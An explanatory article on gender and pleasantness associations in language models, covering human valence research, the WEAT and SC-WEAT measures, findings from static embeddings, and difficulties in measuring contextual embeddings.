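# How Language Models Associate Men and Women with Pleasantness

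## What valence is and how language models represent words

Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text. Some of these patterns concern pleasantness. "Love" and "vomit" appear near different words, so a model learns to represent them differently. "Woman" and "man" also appear near different words, so a model may represent one of them as more pleasant than the other.

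Whether a language model associates women or men more strongly with pleasantness depends on the model and on the measurement. In older systems, which store one fixed list of numbers for each word, female terms mostly lie nearer to pleasant words than male terms do. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, tested five newer models and found that the direction of the association was mixed. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, had four chat models judge who was at fault in everyday conflicts, and the verdicts that changed with a person's gender mostly changed in women's favour. These studies do not all measure the same thing, and distinguishing their measurements requires some psychology and geometry.

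### Valence, arousal and dominance

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word, or what it stands for, feels to people. Psychologists also measure emotional meaning by arousal, which runs from calm to excited, and dominance, which runs from feeling controlled to feeling in control. The three can vary separately. For example, a nap and a wedding are both pleasant, but a wedding is more exciting.

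Researchers measure a word's valence by asking a group of people to rate it on a numerical scale and averaging their ratings. Psychologists call these averages norms. The Berlin Affective Word List, for example, contains ratings for thousands of German words on a scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

An average rating can hide disagreement between raters. In *The good, the bad, and the male*, Conrad and von Scheve picked 57 words from the Berlin list that men had rated at least one point higher than women had, including "lightning", "butcher" and "tobacco". They also picked 57 words with the opposite gap, including "eternity", "witch" and "palace", and 57 with no gap. They then asked 27 female and 27 male students how women in general, and men in general, would rate each word. The guesses followed the real differences, and female and male students guessed alike. A word's valence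 therefore describes a particular population of raters, and for some words it shifts with the share of men and women in that population. This matters for language models because researchers check their measurements of the models against average human ratings.

Researchers have studied valence far more than the other two dimensions, dominance and arousal, partly because it is the easiest to find in language models' word representations. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues cite earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which these representations matched human ratings best on valence, moderately on dominance and only weakly on arousal (correlations below 0.30).

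### The Implicit Association Test

People may not want to tell a researcher which group they prefer, and they may not know. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures associations by how quickly people sort words using two keys. In one round, female names and pleasant words share a key, while male names and unpleasant words share the other. Another round swaps the pairings. If a participant takes 700 milliseconds per word in the female-pleasant round and 800 in the male-pleasant round, the researcher infers that the participant associates women with pleasantness more strongly than they associate men with it.

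Greenwald and colleagues used the method to study race and found that participants paired pleasant words more readily with European American names than with African American names. The most common test of language models' word representations, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of 2017, is modeled on theirs. It replaces reaction time with the similarity between the numbers that represent the words.

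### How people evaluate women and men

On average, people evaluate women as a group more favourably than men. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic named this the women-are-wonderful effect in 1994. They had doubted the common view that people are simply prejudiced against women, and their questionnaire studies found evidence against it. In 1989 they questioned 203 psychology students at Purdue University, who showed a more favourable attitude to women and to the female stereotype. In 1991 they and Stacey Otto questioned 324 Purdue students, measuring attitudes, beliefs about each sex's traits, and emotions separately. The students' attitudes and beliefs favoured women, but their emotions did not. Eagly and Mladinic suggested that people view women favourably because they associate them with nurturing.

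In 2004, Laurie Rudman and Stephanie Goodwin studied automatic preferences among students at Purdue and Rutgers and found that women's preference for their own gender was 4.5 times as strong as men's. Their experiments pointed to several reasons for the gap. Among women but not men, liking for their own gender went together with self-esteem and with identifying with their gender, so each could support the others. Participants also automatically preferred their mothers to their fathers, and they associated men with violence. Among sexually active men, those with a more positive attitude to sex had a stronger automatic preference for women.

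Evidence from children only partly fits this account. Cvencek and colleagues reported in 2011 that four- and five-year-old girls automatically preferred their own gender but boys did not, which is consistent with the preference coming from early attachment to a mother. However, an earlier study of 11-year-olds found no automatic gender preference. The pattern is more consistent in adults. *People Favor In-group Over Out-group Close Friends* (2025) reports six experiments with 2,424 participants. In five of them, women preferred women more strongly in automatic evaluations than in considered ones.

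The largest comparison across countries, *Catching Up with Wonderful Women* (Krys, Capaldi and colleagues, 2018), analysed ratings from 4,519 students in 44 cultures. Each student saw photographs of four women and four men, half of them smiling, and rated each face on eight traits such as "honest", "false", "smart" and "stupid". The instructions did not mention gender. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women's faces averaged 4.69, slightly above the men's 4.59.

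The gap also varied a good deal between societies. In the ten least gender-equal ones, women scored 4.60 and men 4.41. In the ten most equal, women scored 4.78 and men 4.74, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Men's ratings rose clearly with equality, but the rise in women's ratings was too weak to be reliable. Krys and colleagues therefore suggest calling the pattern in unequal societies a "men-are-minimized" effect.

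All the participants were students, and the researchers acknowledge that they should have controlled better for the attractiveness of the faces. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that a language model should match any single human figure, because the size of the human preference depends on who is judging, where they live and what they are judging.

### Why a favourable view need not bring power

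The women-are-wonderful effect exists in societies where men hold most positions of authority. Social psychologists explain this by splitting the evaluation of people into warmth (being kind and well-meaning) and competence (being able). Stereotypes credit women mainly with warmth and have linked men more strongly with competence and dominance. Sharma and colleagues note in their review that warmth and likability rarely confer power or authority.

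Leadership shows the split most clearly. Koenig et al. (2011), in *Are leader stereotypes masculine*, accept that the stereotype of women is more positive overall than that of men, and say that the harm to women as leaders does not come from mainly negative beliefs. Eagly and Karau, in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, attribute it to a mismatch between what people expect of women and what they expect of leaders. Because of this mismatch, they argue, people see women as less suitable candidates for leadership and judge leaderlike behaviour less favourably when a woman shows it.

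Gender stereotypes have changed unevenly over the decades. Eagly, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, says people see the sexes as similar in competence but still believe men have more agency, meaning drive and assertiveness. She connects the belief about agency to the roles people see men and women occupy. When she wrote, women made up 27% of the US Congress and 8% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American corporations.

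A favourable view of women can help keep them subordinate. Benevolent sexism refers to protective, idealizing attitudes that present women as dependent and in need of care. These attitudes reward women for being kind and helpful and penalize those who are not. They are hard to recognize as sexism because they seem warm. Attitudes to men can be similarly mixed. *Bad but Bold* (Glick, Lameiras and colleagues, 2004) measured both hostile and benevolent attitudes towards men among 8,360 people in 16 nations.

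The female stereotype is also not uniformly warm. *Behind Closed Doors*, a paper on gender bias in the workplace, argues that people also think of women as more duplicitous than men, meaning kinder in public than in private. According to the paper, people insist that women should be kind because they suspect that women may not be. A single pleasantness score for "women" would average these positive and negative beliefs.

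It is also uncertain how much automatic liking affects behaviour. In a Purdue University news release by Patterson-Neubert, Goodwin said it was unknown whether someone who automatically likes women will treat men poorly.

A high valence score for "woman" therefore cannot show that a language model will rank women highly for a job. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)*, set out to relate warmth and competence to three older dimensions, evaluation, potency and activity, which correspond roughly to valence, dominance and arousal. A model could place "woman" high on valence and low on dominance, and a test of valence alone would miss the low dominance.

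### Words as lists of numbers

A language model works with numbers, so it turns each word into a list of numbers called a vector or an embedding. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn one vector for each word from the words that occur near it in text, so words with similar surroundings receive similar vectors. These embeddings are called static because a word's vector stays the same in every context. For example, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a loan.

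Static embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In an invented example, "love" has the vector (4, 3), "vomit" (−4, 3), "woman" (3, 4) and "man" (0, 5). Each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and all four arrows have length 5.

Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way. Its formula is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

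where a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 for arrows that point in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For "woman" and "love" it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. For "woman" and "vomit" it is 0. "Man" has a similarity of 0.60 to both. In this toy example "woman" is closer to the pleasant word than to the unpleasant one, and "man" is equally close to the two.

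Projection measures how far a word's vector extends along a direction the researcher chooses in the embedding space, such as a valence direction that separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Here the line from "vomit" to "love" is horizontal, so a word's projection is its first number, which is 3 for "woman" and 0 for "man". Unlike cosine similarity, projection depends on the vector's length. Doubling the vector for "woman" to (6, 8) would double its projection to 6 but leave its cosine similarity to "love" at 0.96.

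The same technique works for other properties. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues built a gender direction from ten pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man" or "girl" and "boy". "Nurse" and "librarian" were towards the female end of this direction, and "doctor" and "pilot" were towards the male end.

### Vectors that change with the sentence

Modern language models, including the GPT family, use the transformer architecture. A transformer computes a new vector, called a contextual embedding, for each word in each sentence, so the vector for "bank" next to "river" differs from the one for "bank" next to "loan".

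A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vectors from the layer below with information from other words in the sentence. One version of GPT-Neo, an open model that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues studied, has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and 24 layers. It therefore produces 24 successive vectors for each word in a sentence, and a researcher has to decide which to measure.

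A word's vector tends to become more similar to those of the surrounding words in higher layers. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used this to measure how a group word affects a neutral word near it. They placed the word "person" in sentences that differed by only one word, such as "affluent" or "destitute", and took the vector for "person" from the top layer. If "person" projected to 0.3 on the valence direction in the "affluent" sentence and to −0.4 in the "destitute" one (again invented numbers), the difference of 0.7 would come from the changed word. Cosine similarity is less dependable in the upper layers because the vectors there point in a narrow range of directions.

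### Effect size

Similarities and projections are hard to interpret on their own, so most studies convert their results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the study of faces by Krys and colleagues, the means were 4.69 and 4.59 and the standard deviation was about 0.64, which gives d = 0.16. In the ten least equal societies d was 0.32, and in the ten most equal it was 0.05.

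An effect size from an embedding has the same form, but its standard deviation measures a different kind of variation. In the face study, the standard deviation measures variation among people. In a test of static embeddings it measures variation among words, and in a test of contextual embeddings it can measure variation among sentences. If female terms score 0.12 on average, male terms score 0.08, and the standard deviation across all the terms is 0.05, then d is 0.8, which counts as large even though the averages are only 0.04 apart. So a d of 0.8 for a model and 0.16 for people does not mean that the association is five times as strong in the model.

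### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Studies of gender and pleasantness in language models measure at least three things: the valence of gender terms, the association of pleasant words with men or women, and the tone of text about men and women. These measures can give opposite results without contradicting each other.

Researchers measure the valence of a gender term, such as "woman" or "he", by comparing its similarity to pleasant words with its similarity to unpleasant words. They measure the gender lean of a pleasant word, such as "gentle" or "triumph", by comparing its similarity to female terms with its similarity to male terms. The following invented similarities show how the two measures can give different results.

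| | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "man" | 0.40 | 0.35 |

"Woman" is 0.20 closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and "man" only 0.05 closer, so "woman" has the higher valence. Yet the pleasant words lean male, because they are closer to "man" (0.40) than to "woman" (0.30), and someone who looked only at them would conclude that the model favours men. The unpleasant words lean male even more strongly. A table like this could arise from a masculine default, the tendency for male to be the unmarked and more frequent case in text and models. This default can bring male terms closer to words of all kinds.

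Research on people needs the same distinction. In *Current gender stereotypes and their evaluative content*, Hosoda and Stone asked 173 students to rate how much each of 300 attributes belonged to each sex, and a separate group of 57 to judge how favourable the attributes were. The students seemed to ascribe much the same attributes to women and men as in earlier years, but how favourably people judged those attributes seemed to be changing. The valence of a stereotype can therefore change while its traits stay associated with the same gender, because the traits themselves become more or less pleasant.

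The tone of what a model writes about men and women depends on its word representations, but also on the prompt and on any training that developers add to shape its answers. Two descriptions can also have the same tone but different content. If a model describes a female employee as "caring" and a male one as "decisive", both descriptions are pleasant, and a measure of valence may show no difference between them. Verdicts of blame, such as those that Sharma and colleagues collected, are even less closely related to word valence, since a model can judge men and women unequally in neutral language.

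Most of this research compares only two genders. Tests usually need matched pairs such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister", and few such pairs exist for nonbinary people. Transgender people, among other groups, are also underrepresented in text, so models have seen fewer examples of the relevant words. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues compared "cisgender" with "transgender" in five models and found that, on average, "transgender" was more associated with unpleasantness, with an effect size of 0.60. This was the strongest of the biases they highlighted, ahead of those for social class and sexual orientation.

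## Male and female terms in static word embeddings

In static embeddings, female terms such as "she" and "sister" are on average slightly more associated with pleasantness than male terms. This difference appears in most of the models and word lists that researchers have tried, but it does not appear reliably for first names. Nearly all of this evidence comes from two closely related formulas, or from projections that are nearly equivalent to them.

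### The WEAT and SC-WEAT formulas

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. To test gender and pleasantness, X could hold female terms, Y male terms, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words. The first step gives every target word w a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where the first mean runs over all the words a in A and the second over all the words b in B. With pleasant and unpleasant attribute words, this score is the valence of w. The effect size then compares the two groups:

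d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y.

A positive d means that X is more closely associated with A than Y is. The largest possible value is 2.

The top line of this formula is a difference between two differences. In the invented example from the previous section, "woman" was 0.20 closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and "man" was only 0.05 closer, which gives 0.15. Starting from the pleasant and unpleasant words gives the same result, since they leaned male by 0.10 and 0.25 respectively. A general tendency of words to lie closer to male terms than to female ones therefore cancels out of the top line.

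To test whether chance could explain a result, researchers shuffle the target words between the two groups. Eight female and eight male terms can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a larger difference than the original division by gender.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* and applied it to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), and European American names more than African American names (d = 1.41). Compared with their male counterparts, female names were closer to family words than to career words (d = 1.81), and female terms were closer to the arts than to mathematics or science. They did not test whether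 female or male terms were more strongly associated with pleasant words.

The single-category version, SC-WEAT, scores one word at a time:

d = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all the words x in A and B.

It can measure the valence of a gender term or the gender association of a pleasant word. In the following invented example, w is "gentle", A contains four female terms and B contains four male terms.

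| Female term | Similarity to "gentle" | Male term | Similarity to "gentle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.30 | he | 0.20 |
| her | 0.28 | him | 0.22 |
| woman | 0.24 | man | 0.26 |
| sister | 0.24 | brother | 0.26 |

The average similarity is 0.265 for the female terms and 0.235 for the male terms, a difference of 0.03. The standard deviation of all eight similarities is also 0.03, so d = 0.03 / 0.03 = 1.0. This is a large lean towards the female terms, even though "gentle" is closer to "man" than to "woman". Real tests use at least eight terms on each side so that no single term can determine the result.

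### Direct tests with good and bad words

In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (2021), Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues ran the WEAT that the original paper lacked. They trained fastText embeddings on seven collections of English text and speech totaling more than 65 million words. These included conversations between parents and small children, telephone calls between adults, old books, and film and television scripts. They compared 13 female terms, such as "she", "mommy" and "grandma", with their 13 male counterparts. The attributes were 14 good words, such as "joy" and "honest", and 14 bad ones, such as "disease" and "murder".

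Pooled over the seven collections, female terms were more associated with the good words than male terms were (d = 0.53, a medium-sized effect). The single-category scores showed that both word lists contributed to this effect, with the good words closer to female terms and the bad words closer to male terms. The effect was largest in the children's own speech (0.96) and slightly reversed in films and television for children (−0.19). In most individual collections, it was not statistically significant. As a check, the same researchers compared the pleasantness of musical instruments and weapons. Instruments were more pleasant in every collection, with effects between 1.32 and 1.50. The embeddings could evidently capture a strong difference in pleasantness, and the difference between female and male terms was much weaker.

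The result of a test with 28 evaluative words also depends heavily on which words are chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that by choosing the attribute words they could make WEAT rank one word as more male or more female than another, with high statistical significance. With only "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, for instance, "door" was significantly more male than "curtain". They point out that gender terms come in pairs, such as "man" and "woman", that are about equally common in most text. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in such pairs, so an unlucky selection is harder to notice, and the obvious remedy is to use far more words.

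### Gender and valence across 20,000 words

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) used nearly every word in a lexicon by Saif Mohammad, in which online raters had judged about 20,000 English words on valence, arousal and dominance. The researchers studied two widely used sets of vectors, GloVe from 2014 and fastText from 2017, both built from large crawls of the web. They used SC-WEAT to measure each word's lean towards eight female terms (female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister) or eight male ones (male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother), then correlated this lean with the human ratings.

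In their discussion, they report a correlation of 0.09 between female lean and valence, and −0.19 between female lean and dominance. Words closer to the female terms tended to be slightly more pleasant, and words closer to the male terms tended to express more control. Their detailed figures differ a little and vary between the two sets of vectors. In the table below, positive numbers mean the property is associated with female terms, and negative numbers mean it is associated with male terms.

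| Words included | Valence, GloVe | Valence, fastText | Dominance, GloVe | Dominance, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rated words | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 most frequent | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 most frequent | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 100 most frequent | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gender lean of 0.20 or more | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Gender lean of 0.50 or more | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
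| Gender lean of 0.80 or more | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.28 | −0.09 |

A correlation of 0.09 is very weak. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the words on two scales and run from −1 to 1. A word's gender lean accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the pleasantness ranks (0.09 squared is about 0.008). If both scales roughly follow a bell curve, the more pleasant of two randomly chosen words will also be the more female one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is still extremely unlikely to be an accident, because it is based on almost 20,000 words, and with that many words even a tiny association is statistically significant.

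In GloVe, the correlation between valence and association with female terms is about twice as high among the 1,000 most frequent words as among all words. A likely reason is that frequent words are more pleasant on average but also lean male more often, so analyzing them together with rare words hides part of the association between pleasantness and female terms. In fastText, the correlation barely changes except among the 100 most frequent words, and a sample that small can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 by chance.

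The correlation also rises when only strongly gendered words remain, up to 0.17 in GloVe and 0.22 in fastText. Some of this increase is automatic, because removing words from the middle of a scale tends to raise any correlation. Even a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to only about 57 pairs in 100, up from 53.

Female terms are closer than male terms to pleasant words but further from dominant ones, even though pleasant words also tend to be dominant in the human ratings (a correlation of 0.49). The link between male terms and dominance is nearly three times as strong as the link between female terms and valence in GloVe, but only half as strong in fastText. Male terms are also associated with arousal (−0.12 in both sets of vectors).

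This combination of pleasantness and lower power resembles benevolent sexism. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), lists of positive and negative words reveal only hostile bias, while ratings of dominance and arousal can also reveal benevolent bias.

Valence and dominance may both be related to women's position in society. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) examined how the female lean of individual adjectives varied with US statistics such as the pay gap and women's share of state legislators. The adjectives that leaned more female where the gaps were smaller were more pleasant and more dominant than those that leaned more female where the gaps were larger. This correlation cannot show whether the language affects the gaps or the reverse.

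### Frequent words lean male

Female terms can be closer to pleasantness even though a majority of common words are closer to male terms. In GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues found that 93 of the 100 most frequent words leaned male, as did 774 of the top 1,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. In fastText, 651 of the top 1,000 leaned male. Among the most common words, a majority of both the pleasant and the unpleasant ones may well lean male. A male lean shared by all words would not change the correlation with valence, because the correlation depends only on which words lean more female than others.

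Caliskan and colleagues interpret the counts as evidence of a masculine default in online English, but part of the pattern may come from the way embeddings handle common words. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) trained embeddings on randomly shuffled text, which removes any real association between a word and men or women. Frequent words still tended to lean male in both GloVe and skip-gram, a word2vec method, and rare words tended to lean female in GloVe. The counts of male-leaning words are therefore an unreliable measure of how much the text itself favours men. The correlations with valence could be distorted too, since pleasant words are more frequent. In GloVe, however, this distortion would tend to make pleasant words look more male, so it probably does not explain why they lean female.

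### Pleasant words and sexual slurs

Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe that had at least a medium association with the female terms and used an algorithm to group them into eleven clusters of similar words. They did the same for the male terms. Several of the female clusters were pleasant or at least harmless. One about beauty contained "lovely", "charming", "delightful" and "wonderful", and others dealt with cooking, fashion, or health and relationships. But two consisted mostly of pornographic terms, sexual profanities and slurs against women. These two also included ordinary words such as "girls", "Mom" and "teen" because of the contexts in which those words appear online.

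None of the male clusters contained similar sexual content. They covered sports, engineering, religion, big technology companies, and numbers and dates. Another, about war and violence, included "kill", "terror" and "combat".

The slurs are compatible with the positive correlation with valence. The correlation covers the whole rated vocabulary and gives each word equal weight, so mildly pleasant words near the female terms can easily outnumber a few dozen very unpleasant ones. It is also relative, so unpleasant words near the male terms, such as those about war, raise it just as pleasant words near the female terms do. The correlation can therefore be accurate and still hide the words most likely to cause harm, for example in a search engine that connects innocent queries about girls with pornography.

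Trait words show the same mixture in milder form. Of 170 personality traits that Charlesworth and colleagues tested, 76% leaned female. The most female included "gentle", "affectionate" and "friendly", but also "worried", "tense" and "shy". The most male included "strong", "stable" and "independent", with "cruel" and "stupid" somewhat further down. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that writers describe women more often because they treat men as the default. If so, most unpleasant traits could lean female too, and the number of pleasant traits that lean female would be weak evidence about valence.

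### Seven models and seventeen word lists

Caliskan and colleagues used one lexicon and two sets of vectors. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) had already tested more lexicons and more embeddings. He used seven pre-trained embeddings: one from word2vec, four from GloVe and two from fastText. Their training texts included Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and the wider web. His main word list, the Harvard General Inquirer, labels 3,623 words as positive or negative.

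Rozado used projections rather than SC-WEAT. He made the female pole of his gender direction by adding the vectors of words such as "female", "woman" and "women", and the male pole by adding those of words such as "male", "man" and "men". He then correlated the projections of the 3,623 words with their positive and negative labels, and repeated this with several pairs of poles. As in the WEAT formula, a lean towards men shared by all the words does not affect the result, because the correlation depends on how positive words compare with negative ones.

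In most of the models, positive words were nearer to the female pole and negative words nearer to the male pole on most of the gender directions. Only the GloVe model trained on Twitter showed no apparent overall difference. Rozado repeated the analysis with 16 more lists of positive and negative words, and the mild association between female terms and positive words persisted. The results were similar across the lists (an average correlation of 0.84) and across the models (0.77). He also randomly removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the words that formed the poles, 500 times each. This often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them.

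These checks make it unlikely that the finding depends on the particular words chosen. But the results from the seven models are weaker evidence than seven independent confirmations would be, because the models' training data overlap. Three were trained on web crawls and two on text that included Wikipedia.

One of the 16 additional lists was the original WEAT's set of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. It showed no association either way on the main gender direction, although the other lists often did. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early version of the WEAT paper, lists the words. The pleasant ones include "diamond", "diploma" and "vacation", and the unpleasant ones include "divorce", "poverty" and "jail". In a list this short, a few words that have their own ties to men or women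 can cancel a weak general tendency. Researchers who used only this list could have concluded that embeddings do not distinguish the sexes by pleasantness.

Rozado argues from his results that concern about bias against women in embeddings is perhaps overstated. Of the 26 papers on gender bias that he found in a literature search, 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men. He accepts that "programmer" and "engineer" are closer to male terms, but notes that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" are too. This is a fair criticism of studies that judge an embedding by a few prestigious jobs. But the problem those studies describe remains, because a hiring program that associates engineering with men can disadvantage women even if it also associates "woman" with pleasant words.

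### How books describe women and men

Words are close together in an embedding when they occur in similar passages, as "wedding" and "bride" do, so closeness does not show that one word describes the other. To find out which adjectives writers apply to women and men, researchers have to look at the grammar of sentences.

Hoyle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, did this with 3.5 million digitized books. A parsing program had already identified which adjective went with which noun, which gave them about 37 million pairs. They combined many gendered nouns, such as "queen", "waiter" and "aunt", and built a statistical model to find adjectives that were unusually common with nouns of one gender. A sentiment lexicon guided the model in sorting the adjectives into positive, negative and neutral. Some of the most distinctive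 were:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Women | beautiful, lovely, chaste, fertile, vivacious | battered, barren, shrewish, unmarried, nagging |
| Men | just, righteous, rational, brave, reliable | unreliable, lawless, brutish, idle, bigoted |

The positive adjectives for women mostly describe appearance, while those for men mostly describe conduct. Hoyle and colleagues compared the 200 most distinctive adjectives in each group and found that those for women referred to the body and to emotions significantly more often. The verbs differed less, although "murder", "fight" and "threaten" were more distinctive of men as subjects.

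The negative adjectives also mix words for people whom others have harmed, such as "battered", with words for faults, such as "bigoted". Rozado warns of the same problem in sentiment lists, which label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first may invite sympathy and the second hostility. A low valence could therefore mean that text presents a group as victims or as wrongdoers.

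Overall, Hoyle and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the distinctive adjectives for women and men were positive or negative, but those for men were significantly more often neutral. If web text resembles books in this respect, more flattering descriptions of women do not explain why female terms are more pleasant in embeddings. However, books and web pages differ in many ways, and the books in this collection span a long period in which descriptions of both sexes changed. The difference in pleasantness could also come from subject matter. GloVe clusters place female terms near weddings and recipes and male terms near battles, and these topics differ in pleasantness whatever the writer thinks of the people involved.

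### First names

First names give different results from gender terms. When Rozado built the poles from popular male and female names instead of words like "man" and "woman", the association with positive words was close to neutral in five of the seven models. A few unusual names are unlikely to explain this, because the result hardly changed when he removed three quarters of the names at random.

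In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) compared male and female names in a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and news reports. They averaged the positive emotion words from a standard psychological word list into one vector and the negative ones into another, then measured how close each name was to both. With the names from the original WEAT, both groups were closer to the positive words, the male names slightly more so. Their account of a much longer list, taken from a baby-name website, is not quite consistent, since they report no clear difference in one place and slightly more positive male names in another. They did not find female names more positive on either list.

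The experiment also shows that short lists of names can mislead. On the original list of eight male and eight female names, the male names were clearly closer to work and the female names to family. On the longer list, the differences between the two groups were only minor. A finding based on the short list may therefore reflect those particular names more than men and women in general.

Names also indicate ethnicity, which has a large effect on valence in static embeddings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a difference of 1.41 between European American and African American names, far larger than any that these studies report for gender and pleasantness. If a list of female names contained more African American names than the list of male names, the imbalance could easily outweigh a small difference between the sexes.

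Static embeddings provide no consistent evidence that male or female first names are more closely associated with pleasantness. This limits how far the findings about "she" and "he" apply in practice. In tasks such as sorting job applications, a name is often the only sign of a person's gender, and an embedding that associates "woman" with pleasantness may not do the same for "Emily".

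## How valence is measured in contextual embeddings

The WEAT needs one vector for each word, but a transformer produces many, so researchers must choose which vectors to compare. The WEAT also relies on cosine similarity, which becomes unreliable in many layers. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed several methods to work around these problems, using models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are small and old by current standards. More recently, researchers have looked for valence directions in newer models and tested whether these directions affect the models' behavior.

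### Why cosine similarity stops working

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in one about a dog trying to get at some bacon. He used BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older non-transformer network. In all three models, a word's vectors became less alike in higher layers. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among them. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" varied more than those for most words, although these words have few separate meanings, so the variation seems to depend on how many kinds of sentence a word occurs in. "He" and "she" occur in nearly every kind, so their vectors may well vary a lot too.

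The vectors also tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. If they pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs of words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, where all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Where random pairs average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 means that two words are less alike than the average pair, even though it would normally suggest that they are closely related.

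Much of this crowding comes from a few very large coordinates. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, report that eight of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's top-layer vectors make up more than 80% of a vector's length. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominate cosine similarity, and that these are not the coordinates that matter most to a model's behaviour.

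The toy vectors from the first section show how a large coordinate can affect cosine similarity. The vectors were (4, 3) for "love", (−4, 3) for "vomit", (3, 4) for "woman" and (0, 5) for "man". The table gives their cosine similarities after each vector gains a third coordinate unrelated to meaning.

| Third number | "woman" and "love" | "woman" and "vomit" | "man" and "love" | "man" and "vomit" |
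|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 for every word | 0.9999 | 0.9975 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| 200 for "vomit", 100 for the rest | 0.9999 | 0.9984 | 0.9990 | 0.9992 |

When every word gains the same 100, all the similarities rise to nearly 1. A WEAT would still give the same effect size, because the differences and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. When "vomit" gains 200 instead, "man" becomes closer to "vomit" than to "love", although the coordinates that carry meaning have not changed. Large coordinates that differ between words for reasons unrelated to meaning are therefore a bigger problem than the crowding of similarities near 1.

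Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardization corrects for these coordinates. It subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, so no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. But the first attempts to adapt the WEAT, in 2019, used cosine similarity without standardization.

### Sentence templates

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the WEAT formula to sentence vectors instead of word vectors. The researchers inserted each word from a WEAT into several sentences with almost no other content, such as "This is Katie." or "There is love." Each model then turned every sentence into one vector. For BERT, this was the vector of a special marker at the start of the input; for the first GPT model, it was the vector of the last item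 in the sentence; and for ELMo, it was an average over all the words.

May and colleagues tested seven systems, and the newer ones mostly showed weaker associations. For example, averaged GloVe vectors associated European American names with pleasantness more than African American names (d = 0.52 with sentences), but BERT showed almost no difference (0.05). They warned against concluding that BERT was less biased, because the test can detect bias but cannot rule it out.

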